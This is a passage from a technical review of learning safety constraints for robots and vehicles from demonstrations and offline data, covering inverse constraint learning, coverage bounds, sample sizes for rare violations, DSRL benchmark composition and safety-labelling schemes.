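One of the three candidates marks all eight unvisited cells as unsafe, which is the rule "only what was recorded is allowed". This rule remains a candidate in every problem of this type, because each route inferred to be unsafe must contain at least one unsafe state, and marking more states as unsafe never violates that requirement. The detours therefore rule out "everything is allowed" but cannot rule out the opposite extreme. Only more safe data, or a preference for small unsafe sets, can shrink the set of states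 marked unsafe.

### Only the outer shell

Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on what any number of optimal demonstrations can establish. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, the learner can be certain that a state is unsafe only if that state lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set:

$$\mathcal{A}_l \subseteq \{\, x \in \mathcal{A} : \text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } \mathcal{A} \text{ is at most } \Delta x \,\}$$

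Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the true unsafe set and $\mathcal{A}_l$ is the part of it that the learner can establish with certainty. The result holds because the learner can conclude that a particular state makes a lower-cost route unsafe only if it knows that every other state on the route is safe. The states just before and after the unsafe state are then safe, so it is at most one step from a safe state. As the time steps become shorter, the shell shrinks to the edge of $\mathcal{A}$.

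At 10 m/s and ten samples a second, one step is 1 m, so a learner could at best establish that the outermost metre of an obstacle is unsafe. This would be enough for a robot with the same step size, since it can't cross a complete shell of that thickness in one step. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the shell that the learner finds may have gaps. When the demonstrator minimizes path length, a long straight wall yields little evidence because no shortcut passes through just one state behind it. In the experiments, the states that the algorithm could guarantee to be unsafe usually covered much less than the true unsafe set.

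Knowing the constraint's form can remove the limit. In one test, a simulated vehicle crossed hilly ground where it would slip on steep slopes. Given the slope at each point, the algorithm recovered the exact maximum safe slope from a single safe route. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) generalised this to constraints of a known shape, such as boxes. The method classifies states, including those far from any demonstration, as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or unsure. If the number of boxes is unknown, the guarantees require an upper bound on it. The data can't provide that bound, because there may always be another box that no demonstrator had a reason to go around.

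### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Inference from detours assumes that the demonstrator would have taken a better safe route if there was one, but people often don't. If the demonstrated route's cost $C$ may be up to a fraction $\delta$ above the best safe cost, only routes with a cost below $C/(1+\delta)$ are certain to be unsafe. When cost is travel time, a 20-second drive with $\delta = 0.25$ gives a threshold of 16 seconds. A 17-second alternative might be safe, but a learner that ignores the margin would forbid part of it. A larger margin prevents such mistakes but leaves fewer routes to learn from.

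Chou and colleagues tested this with people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They assumed that any route with a cost below 90% of that of the driver's route was unsafe, and that the probability of a route being unsafe fell linearly from 1 at 90% to 0 at 100%. The resulting map had the highest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some inferred labels would be wrong. The test covered only one simple task, and the 10% margin was an assumption about the drivers.

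Artificial demonstrators show a similar effect. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) used one expert trajectory and the form of the constraint to estimate how far back a simulated robot may go. Their method put the limit at −2.98 for a two-legged "cheetah", close to the true −3, but at −2.05 for a four-legged "ant". They link the ant's larger error to its demonstrations, which fit the mathematical conditions for an optimal trajectory less well.

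The limit learned for the ant is too cautious, because it forbids a strip that was safe. Poor demonstrators will often cause this kind of error, because the learner treats every unnecessary detour as evidence of danger. A wrong assumption about the goal has the same effect. If a driver avoids a road because it is ugly, a learner that assumes drivers care only about travel time will infer that the road is forbidden.

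The opposite error comes from hazards that never tempted anyone. The optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, express this through a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$, which measures how much the demonstrator would gain at step *t* from a slightly looser constraint. With a constraint of the form $g(s_t, a_t) \le 0$, an optimal demonstrator satisfies

$$\lambda_t \, g(s_t, a_t) = 0$$

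At any step where the demonstrator is strictly inside the limit, *g* is below zero and $\lambda_t$ must be zero, so the step contains no evidence about where the limit lies. A learner can locate a limit only if the demonstrator reaches it. Careful people tend to leave a margin, which makes it harder to learn a constraint from their recordings, though the recordings are safer to collect.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

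Listing every route that earns more reward than the demonstrated one is practical on a small grid but not for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning replaces the list with a policy that searches for reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step loop. First, the learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraint, which initially forbids nothing. It then compares this policy with the demonstrations and forbids places that the policy visits and the demonstrator does not. The loop ends when the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

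Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the problem as a game:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over a run, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, *r* is the known reward, *c* is the learned cost and $\lambda$ is its weight. The policy $\pi$ is chosen to outperform the demonstrator on reward minus weighted cost, while *c* is chosen to prevent this by assigning costs to whatever $\pi$ does and the demonstrator doesn't.

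The ambiguity from the grid returns here. Kim and colleagues point out that many algorithms keep the policy slightly random, so it reaches every state occasionally. The best response is then a cost on every state that the demonstrator didn't visit, which again allows only what was recorded.

The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' survey gives the version by Scobee and Sastry, in which the learner chooses a set *U* of forbidden state-action pairs:

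$$\max_{U}\; \log P(\text{routes that } U \text{ rules out}) - \alpha\,|U|$$

No demonstration may violate the constraint. $P$ gives exponentially more weight to routes with higher reward, $|U|$ is the number of forbidden pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each pair. The algorithm adds one forbidden pair at a time, starting with those that block the routes with the highest reward. Forbidden pairs can't be counted when states are continuous, so a similar penalty keeps the cost function at zero in most places.

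Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the smallest constraint one action at a time. If an action that the demonstrator never takes would earn more than the demonstrator's own behaviour, it must violate the constraint. If it would earn less, the demonstrator had no reason to take it even if it was safe, so the learner can't tell whether it is safe and allows it.

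The preference for small constraints is a guess, and it can lead the learner to treat something unsafe as safe. On the 5 by 5 grid, it rules out the candidate in which both doubtful cells are unsafe and leaves a tie between the other two. If both cells really are unsafe, the learner will declare one of them safe. The learner also permits any action that is both dangerous and unprofitable, which does no harm as long as nobody has a reason to take it.

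Most of these methods are not offline, because each round of the loop trains a new policy in a simulator or the real environment. Zhang and colleagues count ICSDICE, by Quan and colleagues (2024), as the main earlier offline method. It learns from a fixed dataset that includes behaviour that may break the constraint. Zhang and colleagues' own method, CF-KKT, learns the constraint from a dataset of only safe demonstrations, using a learned dynamics model to generate higher-reward alternatives.

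Zhang and colleagues prove that such an alternative must contain a violation if its reward, plus the best safe reward available afterwards, exceeds what the demonstrator earns from the same starting point. The proof requires that the demonstrator's trajectory is the best of all safe ones, that the reward is known, and that the dynamics are known exactly. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice, and use the result as a rule of thumb for choosing training examples.

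In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's map of the forbidden area overlapped with the true one by 71% on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area forbidden in both maps divided by the area forbidden in at least one. However, the evaluation counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so it tested how well each method located the unsafe positions but not how well it estimated how much of the maze was unsafe.

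On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. The ant in a blocked corridor still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps in violation, down from 82. Only the constraint learner was limited to safe demonstrations. The policies seem to have also learned from the wider dataset, after the constraint filtered out steps that looked unsafe.

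### Failure and inevitable failure

A good driver avoids hitting a wall, and also avoids being 8 m from it at 10 m/s, when braking can no longer prevent the crash. Demonstrations by such a driver contain neither state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal demonstrator who must avoid failure behaves exactly like one who must avoid every state from which failure is inevitable, so demonstrations cannot show which constraint applies. It also proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which is everything outside the feasible states.

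This is useful for a robot that moves in the same way as the demonstrator. The elimination procedure described earlier cannot remove any safe-but-infeasible state without recorded violations. Demonstrations by an optimal driver can reveal such states without any crashes, if the learner knows the driver's goal and can work out which faster approaches the driver rejected. The drawback is that the learned constraint depends on the driver's braking ability as well as the wall's position.

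### Where a constraint has to be right

A learned constraint with large errors may still keep a robot safe if the robot's policy never leads it to where the errors are. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) formalize this idea in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. In their setup, a given policy proposes an action in each state. If the constraint forbids that action, the controller takes the nearest permitted one instead.

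An action is dangerous if it leads from a feasible state to inevitable failure. Massiani and colleagues define the critical set as the dangerous actions that are at least as close to the policy's proposed action as the best safe action is. The controller would choose these actions if the constraint wrongly allowed them. They prove that a constraint that permits the best safe actions gives the same behaviour as a perfect one if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. It may wrongly permit any other dangerous action. For example, if a policy always proposes to brake near walls, it doesn't matter whether the constraint forbids full acceleration there.

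This was tested on a simple simulated hovercraft, with one number for its state and one for its action. After 196 steps of practice, the learned constraint covered only 57% of the safe actions. Even so, the resulting policy differed from the best safe policy by just 2% of the action range on average, and by at most 10%.

The hovercraft failed four times during live practice. The actions it proposed included the critical ones, so it could try them and rule them out. An offline learner cannot try actions. It can estimate which dangerous actions its policy will favour, but if the dataset contains no examples of them, it can rule them out only by inference from the demonstrator's choices.

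This may work quite well for a policy with the same goal as the demonstrator, since the shortcuts the policy would otherwise take are the ones the demonstrator rejected. However, the critical set is specific to one policy. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the policy with one that proposed actions at random, every dangerous action from a feasible state became critical. A high-level policy that is still exploring or has a new task may therefore need a much more accurate constraint than one performing the demonstrator's task.

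### Carrying a constraint over to new tasks

The practical reason to learn a constraint, rather than just a safe policy, is that it can be reused in new tasks. Liu and colleagues' survey compares a constraint with a penalty in the reward. Suppose a forbidden shortcut gives a reward of 10 and the safe route gives 9. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the shortcut's reward to 8.5, which explains why the demonstrator took the safe route. If the safe route gives only 8 in a new task, an agent with the penalty takes the shortcut for 8.5, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

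Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint protects new tasks. Both assume that all tasks share the same safety constraint and dynamics and differ only in their rewards.

The stricter condition lets the learner identify the constraint exactly, so the learned constraint holds for any new task. It requires as many optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each limited by the constraint and none behaving as a mixture of the others. On a 5 by 5 grid with eight moves per cell, this could take up to 200 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions quite strong and regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems.

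The weaker condition is that the tasks in the dataset and the new tasks are random draws from the same source. With enough tasks, the policy is then approximately as safe as the demonstrators on average. The bound on the number of tasks grows with the square of the run length, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. As with a cost budget, the average can hide a bad case. A task that comes up once in a thousand draws has little effect on the average, even if the constraint fails on it completely.

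One study tested its method on a simulated ant in a maze whose walls were invisible to the learner. A constraint learned from one route contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate constraints and combining them didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze. The published scores are for the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so they are more direct evidence that varied data helps than that the learner would be safe on a new task. The learner also practised in a version of the maze without walls, which a purely offline learner could not do.

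The result by Qadri and colleagues implies that a learned constraint can be unsafe if the dynamics change. A constraint learned from a car that can brake at 5 m/s² would allow a speed of 10 m/s at 15 m from a wall. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car would need 20 m to stop, so it could not avoid the crash.

The other assumption, that all tasks have the same safety constraint, does not hold for the household robot in the SAFER paper, which may drop a sponge on the stove but not a cast-iron pot. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) describes a similar case in which a robot may freely turn and move a dry sponge above electronic devices but must handle a cup of water there much more carefully.

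Suppose the learner's state description includes the gripper's position but not the object it holds. The sponge demonstrations then show that opening the gripper above the stove is safe. In the pot demonstrations, the robot takes longer to lower the pot gently, so the learner infers that the quicker drop must be unsafe. No constraint on gripper positions can satisfy both conclusions. When a demonstration contradicts an inferred unsafe route, Chou and colleagues' 2018 algorithm discards the inferred route. Because of the sponge demonstrations, the learner would then lose its only evidence that dropping the pot is dangerous.

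If the state description includes the object, a single constraint can cover both tasks, because "pot above stove" and "sponge above stove" become different states. But the sponge recordings then don't help the learner infer the rule for pots unless it also has information about which properties matter, such as weight. Without that information, the data has to cover each kind of object separately, and for an object that no demonstrator held, the learner must again either allow everything or forbid everything.

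## How much data, and of what kind

A learner can infer a constraint from demonstrators' detours only if the demonstrators' goal is known. Otherwise it needs recorded violations, and how long these take to collect depends mainly on how rare they are.

### Counting rare events

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of trajectories contains a violation and that the trajectories are independent. The chance that $n$ trajectories include at least one violation is

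$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one trajectory in 1,000 contains a violation, a dataset needs about 3,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. For another violation rate $p$, it needs about $3/p$ trajectories.

A single violation is seldom enough to learn from. At one violation per 1,000 trajectories, a dataset needs 50,000 trajectories to contain fifty violations on average, and about 62,000 for a 95% chance of containing at least fifty. The datasets in DSRL average about 2,000 trajectories per task. At the same rate, a dataset of that size would contain two violations on average and have a 14% chance of containing none.

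Some kinds of violation are rarer than others. If skids on ice make up 2% of a car's accidents, a record of fifty accidents has a 36% chance of containing no skids, and collecting fifty skids would take 2.5 million trajectories on average. An estimate of how much data is needed should therefore start from the rate of the rarest kind of violation that the policy has to learn from data, not from the overall rate.

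Designers rarely know $p$ in advance, and a small pilot may not help much. If 1,000 pilot trajectories contain no violation, the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, collecting fifty violations would take about 17,000 trajectories. The number needed grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

It also matters whether one counts steps or accidents. If a car slides off the road for five seconds and the recorder takes ten samples a second, the dataset gains fifty violating steps, but they all show the same car on the same road at nearly the same speed. Statisticians use a simple formula for clustered data of this kind. If each accident contributes $m$ steps and the correlation between steps of the same accident is $\rho$, then $n$ steps are worth about

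$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.9$, 1,000 violating steps from 20 accidents are worth about 22. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, so it is a rough guide for a neural network, but it explains why neighbouring steps of one accident count as little more than one example.

Neighbouring steps from the same accident add some information. The last eleven steps before the car hits the wall cover eleven different distances from it, and a learner given the outcome of the run can treat all of them as dangerous. They don't show what happens at another speed or on a wet road, which requires data from another accident. Slack and colleagues report the size of SAFER's dataset in steps, but a million steps could include thousands of brief contacts with the box or a few dozen long ones.

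### Cells, features and the boundary

Even a dataset with plenty of violations may lack them in the situations that the policy will meet. One crude way to measure coverage is to split each dimension of the state into ten ranges and count the cells. A state with two dimensions, speed and distance to the wall, has 100 cells. Adding another vehicle's distance and speed and the road's grip and slope brings the total to six dimensions and a million cells. At ten samples a second, a car would need 28 hours to visit every cell once, even if it never returned to one, and cars in real traffic constantly return to the same few cells.

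A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has $10^{14}$ cells, and visiting them all at the same rate would take more than 300,000 years. Robots learn from far less data, so they can't need to visit every cell. Several things reduce the amount of data they need.

One thing that reduces the data needed is known structure. If the designer knows the stopping-distance formula and lacks only the braking limit, a few hard stops at any speed also provide information about stopping distances at every other speed, so the 100 cells no longer need separate examples.

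Good features have a similar effect when the exact rule is unknown. A feature is a quantity computed from the state, such as the distance left over after full braking. If danger depends only on that margin, the learner can treat two cars with the same margin as the same case, even if their speeds differ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) formalizes this for problems that are linear in known features. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the relevant features, and the number of samples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. However, the features may leave out something important. If they ignore grip, the learner will treat wet and dry roads as the same, however much data it has.

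The third is that most cells are easy to classify. A car 100 m from the wall at walking pace is clearly safe and one 1 m away at 10 m/s is clearly unsafe, so the learner needs only a handful of examples of each. It needs detail only near the boundary between feasible and infeasible states, which passes through roughly a tenth of the cells, about 100,000 of the million. It needs detail in even fewer cells if the policy will approach only part of that boundary.

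Ordinary driving records have few examples near the constraint boundary, because careful drivers keep their distance. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* lists coverage near this boundary as a limitation of its method, FOCAL, and warns that poor coverage can cause either violations or too much caution. Near misses are therefore useful. A hard stop with 1 m to spare shows, without causing damage, that a state close to the boundary is feasible, but it provides evidence only about the safe side.

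### Coverage in the sample-size theorems

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often the data include a situation with how often the best policy would meet it. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove a bound of this type for offline learning with constraints. Let $\mu^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best constraint-satisfying policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the share of the data with the same state and action. The coverage term is the largest ratio between them:

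$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^*(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

With high probability, the learned policy's average reward per step falls short of the best policy's by at most $\varepsilon_n$, and it misses each constraint by at most $\varepsilon_n$, where

$$\varepsilon_n = \widetilde{O}\left(C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $K$ is the number of constraints and candidate functions the learner considers. The tilde notation omits constants and slowly growing factors. The logarithm also changes slowly, so the result depends mostly on $C^*$ and $n$.

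Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time braking hard close to the wall, while the recorded drivers spend 0.1% of theirs doing so. The ratio $C^*$ is then 100. Doubling the dataset size $n$ with more recordings of the same drivers reduces the error bound by 29%, but hard braking is still 0.1% of the data, so $C^*$ is still 100. Matching the bound for a dataset with $C^* = 1$ would take 10,000 times as many samples.

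Changing the drivers is far more efficient than collecting more data, because the dataset can stay the same size. If half of the recordings came from test drivers who spend 10% of their time braking hard near the wall, that behaviour would make up about 5% of the data and its ratio would fall from 100 to about 2.

If the best policy does something that never appears in the data, $C^*$ is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the corresponding result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems without constraints. With infinite $C^*$, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data. When $C^*$ is finite, the number of samples grows in proportion to $C^*$ in their result and with its square in Ko and colleagues' bound. Poorer coverage requires more data in both cases, but how much more depends on the setting and the algorithm.

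Ko and colleagues' method needs less data coverage than many earlier methods for constrained problems. Those methods repeatedly adjust the penalty for violations, and each time they have to estimate the cost of the current policy. The data therefore has to cover these intermediate policies too, even though some differ from the recorded behaviour. Ko and colleagues instead search directly over how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the data only has to cover the best policy.

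A dataset can cover the best policy perfectly and still contain no unsafe examples. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that $C^*$ is 1 when the data come from the best policy itself. Coverage is then perfect by this measure, even if the policy never commits a violation and the dataset therefore contains none. The theorem still holds, because a learner can copy the behavior in the data. But the learner may not be able to identify unsafe states, which becomes a problem as soon as it has a different task.

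Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also expect the error to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ under good coverage, and they argue that most measures of coverage depend very little on the reward. The ratio $C^*$ contains no reward, but the best policy depends on the reward. For example, a dataset of deliveries on quiet roads could have a $C^*$ of 2 for another quiet delivery and an infinite $C^*$ for a motorway route. This matters especially for skills, which are learned for use in tasks that nobody recorded.

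Three assumptions limit how directly a designer can use Ko and colleagues' bound:

- The samples are independent, so fifty steps from one skid don't count as fifty samples.
- The learner knows an upper limit on $C^*$ in advance, although nobody can calculate $C^*$ without knowing the best policy.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A budget of zero violations leaves no room, because costs cannot be negative, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

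The formula also shows why strict limits need so much data. To estimate a violation rate to within one in 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon_n$ must be at most 0.001, so $1/\varepsilon_n^2$ is at least a million. The formula then multiplies this by $(C^*)^2$ and the logarithm. Such bounds allow for unfavourable cases, so a real problem may need much less data, but finding out how much less takes experiments.

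### Size curves for robot manipulation

The most direct way to test the effect of dataset size is to train the same method on datasets of different sizes and plot the results. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for safe skill learning methods like SAFER, but imitation learning has a detailed one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots, whereas the literature relies mostly on simulation.

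In one experiment, people used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate pouring water from 32 bottles, with 120 demonstrations per bottle. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 3,765 demonstrations. They trained 21 policies on different numbers of bottles and different fractions of the demonstrations, then tested each policy 40 times on eight bottles that were not in the training data. They used the same design for a second task, placing a computer mouse on its pad.

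The variety of training objects mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. With eight training objects, the policies scored above 0.8 out of 1 on both tasks, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. For pouring, using only an eighth of the demonstrations hurt performance badly with eight bottles but made almost no difference with 32, where about 470 demonstrations worked nearly as well as all 3,765.

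The pattern was similar when the researchers varied the room instead of the object. Performance in new rooms kept improving as they added rooms, but using all of the demonstrations from each room was hardly better than using half. They recommend visiting as many places as possible, using a different object in each, and recording about 50 demonstrations there, which makes 1,600 demonstrations for 32 places. Four people spent one afternoon collecting enough demonstrations for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

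This fits the theory well. More demonstrations with the same bottle increase $n$, while a new bottle improves coverage.

However, the study mainly measures success, not safety. Testers divided each task into two or three stages, such as grasping, pouring and putting down the bottle, and gave up to three points for each stage. These scores don't give a violation rate, so a success rate of 90% doesn't show whether the other 10% of attempts ended with a harmless miss or a broken glass. Forty trials per policy would also be too few to detect a rare accident, since an event that happens once in 1,000 trials has only a 4% chance of appearing in 40.

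The rarity of unsafe examples is another reason not to apply the plateau to safety. If one demonstration in 1,000 includes a spill, cutting the dataset from 3,765 demonstrations to 470 would barely change the pouring score, but would reduce the expected number of recorded spills from about four to one half. The smaller dataset could therefore contain no unsafe examples. Variety probably helps with safety too, since different rooms contain different hazards, but this study doesn't test that.

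### Size curves for offline safe learning

The curves that do measure safety come from simulation. Liu and colleagues, who built DSRL, reduced its datasets to several sizes and found that most methods had lower costs with more data. The effect was most noticeable for BCQ-Lag and CPQ, which estimate the future cost of each action. CDT, which predicts actions from past behaviour and a target for reward and cost, performed well with sparse data. The difference may arise because future cost is hard to estimate, and an error that would hardly affect reward can push a policy over its cost budget.

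The FOCAL experiments give exact figures for four DSRL tasks. They compare FOCAL with FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, after training on 25%, 50% and 100% of the trajectories. Each figure averages three training runs. On BallCircle and HalfCheetah, costs stayed at or near zero at every size. The other two tasks were more sensitive:

| Task and method | Reward at 25% / 50% / 100% | Cost at 25% / 50% / 100% |
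|---|---|---|
| AntRun, FISOR | 0.40 / 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.22 / 0.03 |
| AntRun, FOCAL | 0.26 / 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.18 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle, FISOR | 0.43 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.04 / 0.00 |
| DroneCircle, FOCAL | 0.55 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

A cost of 1 is the whole budget, so every policy stayed within it on average. The paper concludes that FOCAL still works with less data but loses some reward. But the table also shows that safety sometimes worsened. On AntRun, FISOR lost only about a tenth of its reward with a quarter of the data, while its cost rose from 3% of the budget to 67%. On DroneCircle, FOCAL lost no reward, but its cost rose from zero to about half the budget. A designer who chose the dataset's size by reward alone would have missed both increases in cost.

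The curves stop at a quarter of the data, which is still several hundred trajectories per task, so they don't show how small a dataset can get before learning fails. Random subsampling also leaves the mix of behaviour roughly unchanged, so if violations are common in the full dataset, they remain common in the smaller one.

### What DSRL contains

DSRL's tasks have over 75,000 trajectories between them:

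| Type of task | Tasks | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation by a point robot or a car | 16 | 40,310 |
| Running or swimming under a speed limit | 5 | 11,399 |
| Short running and circling tasks | 8 | 14,498 |
| Driving on roads of varying difficulty and traffic | 9 | 9,000 |

All of this data comes from training runs, not from people or robots at work. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms by trial and error, gradually raising or lowering the cost budget, and recorded the trajectories. They also kept the policies fairly random to produce more varied behaviour.

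They then merged the recordings and applied a density filter, which plots each trajectory by total cost and total reward and deletes some of those in crowded areas. The learner gets examples of many different compromises between reward and safety, but the proportions in the dataset don't reflect how often each kind of trajectory occurred. For example, if a log had 9,990 nearly identical clean drives and ten crashes, and the filter kept 20 of the clean drives and all ten crashes, the share of crashes would rise from 0.1% to 33%.

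The mix of safe and unsafe trajectories has a large effect on what a method learns. Liu and colleagues trained one behaviour cloning policy on all trajectories and another on only those within the cost budget. The second policy had less training data but was much safer, though it earned less reward. On the eight short running and circling tasks, average cost fell from 3.36 to 0.82 times the budget and average reward from 0.64 to 0.52. On the driving tasks, cost fell from 2.06 to 0.58 times the budget and reward from 0.42 to 0.18.

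Liu and colleagues also removed particular kinds of trajectory. When they deleted the low-cost trajectories with the highest rewards, the highest rewards left in the data came with high costs, and the learned policies usually had high costs on the running and circling tasks. Deleting the high-cost trajectories with the highest rewards tended to make the policies safer. Discarding safe recordings because they look routine could therefore make a policy less safe if those recordings are also the ones that show how to do the task well.

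Some of the datasets contain very few trajectories without violations. One FOCAL experiment uses three of the speed-limit tasks, AntVelocity, Hopper and HalfCheetah, where fewer than 3% of trajectories have zero cost. For AntVelocity, that is fewer than 70 of about 2,200 trajectories. By contrast, demonstrations by careful people typically contain very few violations, as Zhang and Guo observed. The three tasks reward an agent for moving forward and penalise it for going too fast, so frequent violations are unsurprising. Unlike a car hitting a wall, these violations are also mild, because the robot can slow down again.

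*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* tests FOCAL on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, because there were too few clean trajectories to train on alone. For AntVelocity, these 449 trajectories still had an average cost of 10.46, slightly over the budget of 10. FOCAL had no violations on any of the three tasks, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, and hardly changed on HalfCheetah. The experiment shows that FOCAL can stay safe when the violations in its training data are milder. It doesn't test learning from data with few or no violations, which requires other changes to the benchmark.

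A good score on these tasks is therefore evidence that a learner does well when its data contains many violations, but it is weak evidence that the learner would do well with a fleet log of similar size in which only two of 2,000 drives end in a collision.

The mix of safe and unsafe trajectories may also distort comparisons between methods. Behaviour cloning copies everything, so it is an easy baseline to beat when nearly every trajectory in the dataset breaks the rule. In a log where 99.9% of drives are clean, cloning would copy mostly safe behaviour and a method that learns from violations would have almost none to learn from, so its advantage over cloning could shrink or disappear.

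## Choosing safety labels and coping with wrong ones

A learner can learn little about safety from a log of 2,000 drives with two collisions until someone finds and labels the collisions. DSRL's users can skip this work because the simulator computes the cost of every step. With recordings of real cars or robots, a designer has to choose what people should label and plan for wrong labels.

### What each kind of label costs and reveals

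The options differ mainly in how many judgements they require. The table assumes a run of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten samples a second.

| Label | Judgements | What the learner gets | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark on every step | 1,000 | Every step that broke the rule | Which earlier action led to it |
| A mark on each 50-step segment | 20 | The five-second stretches that went wrong | Which steps within them |
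| The moment a supervisor stopped the run | 1 | Roughly when the first violation came | Its cause, and anything after the stop |
| One bit for the whole run | 1 | Whether the run broke the rule | When and why |
| A comparison of two clips | 1 per pair | Which clip is safer | Whether either clip is safe |

Recording when a supervisor stops a run often takes little extra effort, because the supervisor is already watching. In a run of 1,000 steps, the stop time picks out one step, which gives as much information as up to ten yes-or-no answers, compared with one for a single yes-or-no label on the whole run.

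Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, compromise between step marks and a single bit. At regular checkpoints, the labeller records whether the run has broken the rule so far. A "no" at step 20 and a "yes" at step 40 mean the first violation came between steps 21 and 40. With 1,000 labelled runs per experiment, they increased the interval between checkpoints from 20 steps to 100. A simulated four-legged robot stayed well within its limit of 25 violations per run, but the average for a two-legged walker rose from 22.6 to 28.0.

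*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) introduced RLSF, a method in which an evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then marks its segments. It uses segments where possible because marks on single states are expensive to collect from people. However, one bad step can make the harmless steps around it look bad too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ran RLSF on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20. The learned cost of the final policy was about 90 per run, but its true cost was 8. The robot became so cautious that it earned a quarter of the reward of a policy trained on the true costs. Li and colleagues blame feedback that covers too long a stretch of behaviour.

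If the safety rule is a budget of violations for the whole run, segment labels also need their own definition of "unsafe". *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) scales the budget to the segment's length, which makes the rule stricter. If a 200-step run may contain ten violations, a 50-step segment may contain 2.5. A run with four violations in total is within the full budget, but if all four fall in one segment, that segment counts as unsafe.

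Researchers disagree about whether comparisons are a cheap source of information about constraints. Li and colleagues say they are. Gong and colleagues describe safety comparisons as scarce and costly, so they ask people to compare only how well two clips perform the task, and to label each clip separately as safe or unsafe. The answer probably depends on which clips people see. It is easy to prefer a clean drive to a near miss, but if 99.9% of drives are clean, 99.8% of random pairs contain no violation, so someone would first have to find the clips with violations.

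### Which step to blame

Even when every step is labelled correctly, the labels can mislead a learner about which action was dangerous. Suppose the driver heading for the wall at 10 m/s coasts past the 10 m point, the last chance to stop, and brakes fully only at 8 m. The car hits the wall 1.3 seconds after passing the 10 m point. A collision label marks only the final step as unsafe, when the driver is already braking fully, and the coasting that caused the crash is still labelled "safe". If the learner takes these labels literally, they give it evidence against braking near walls but not against coasting towards them.

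A designer who knows the stopping time can backdate the label. Full braking from 10 m/s takes two seconds, so marking the last 20 steps before each crash would include the mistake, along with about seven earlier steps from which the car could still have stopped. Backdating is harder when the delay varies. For example, a robot arm can stop within a few steps, but a dropped glass takes longer to land.

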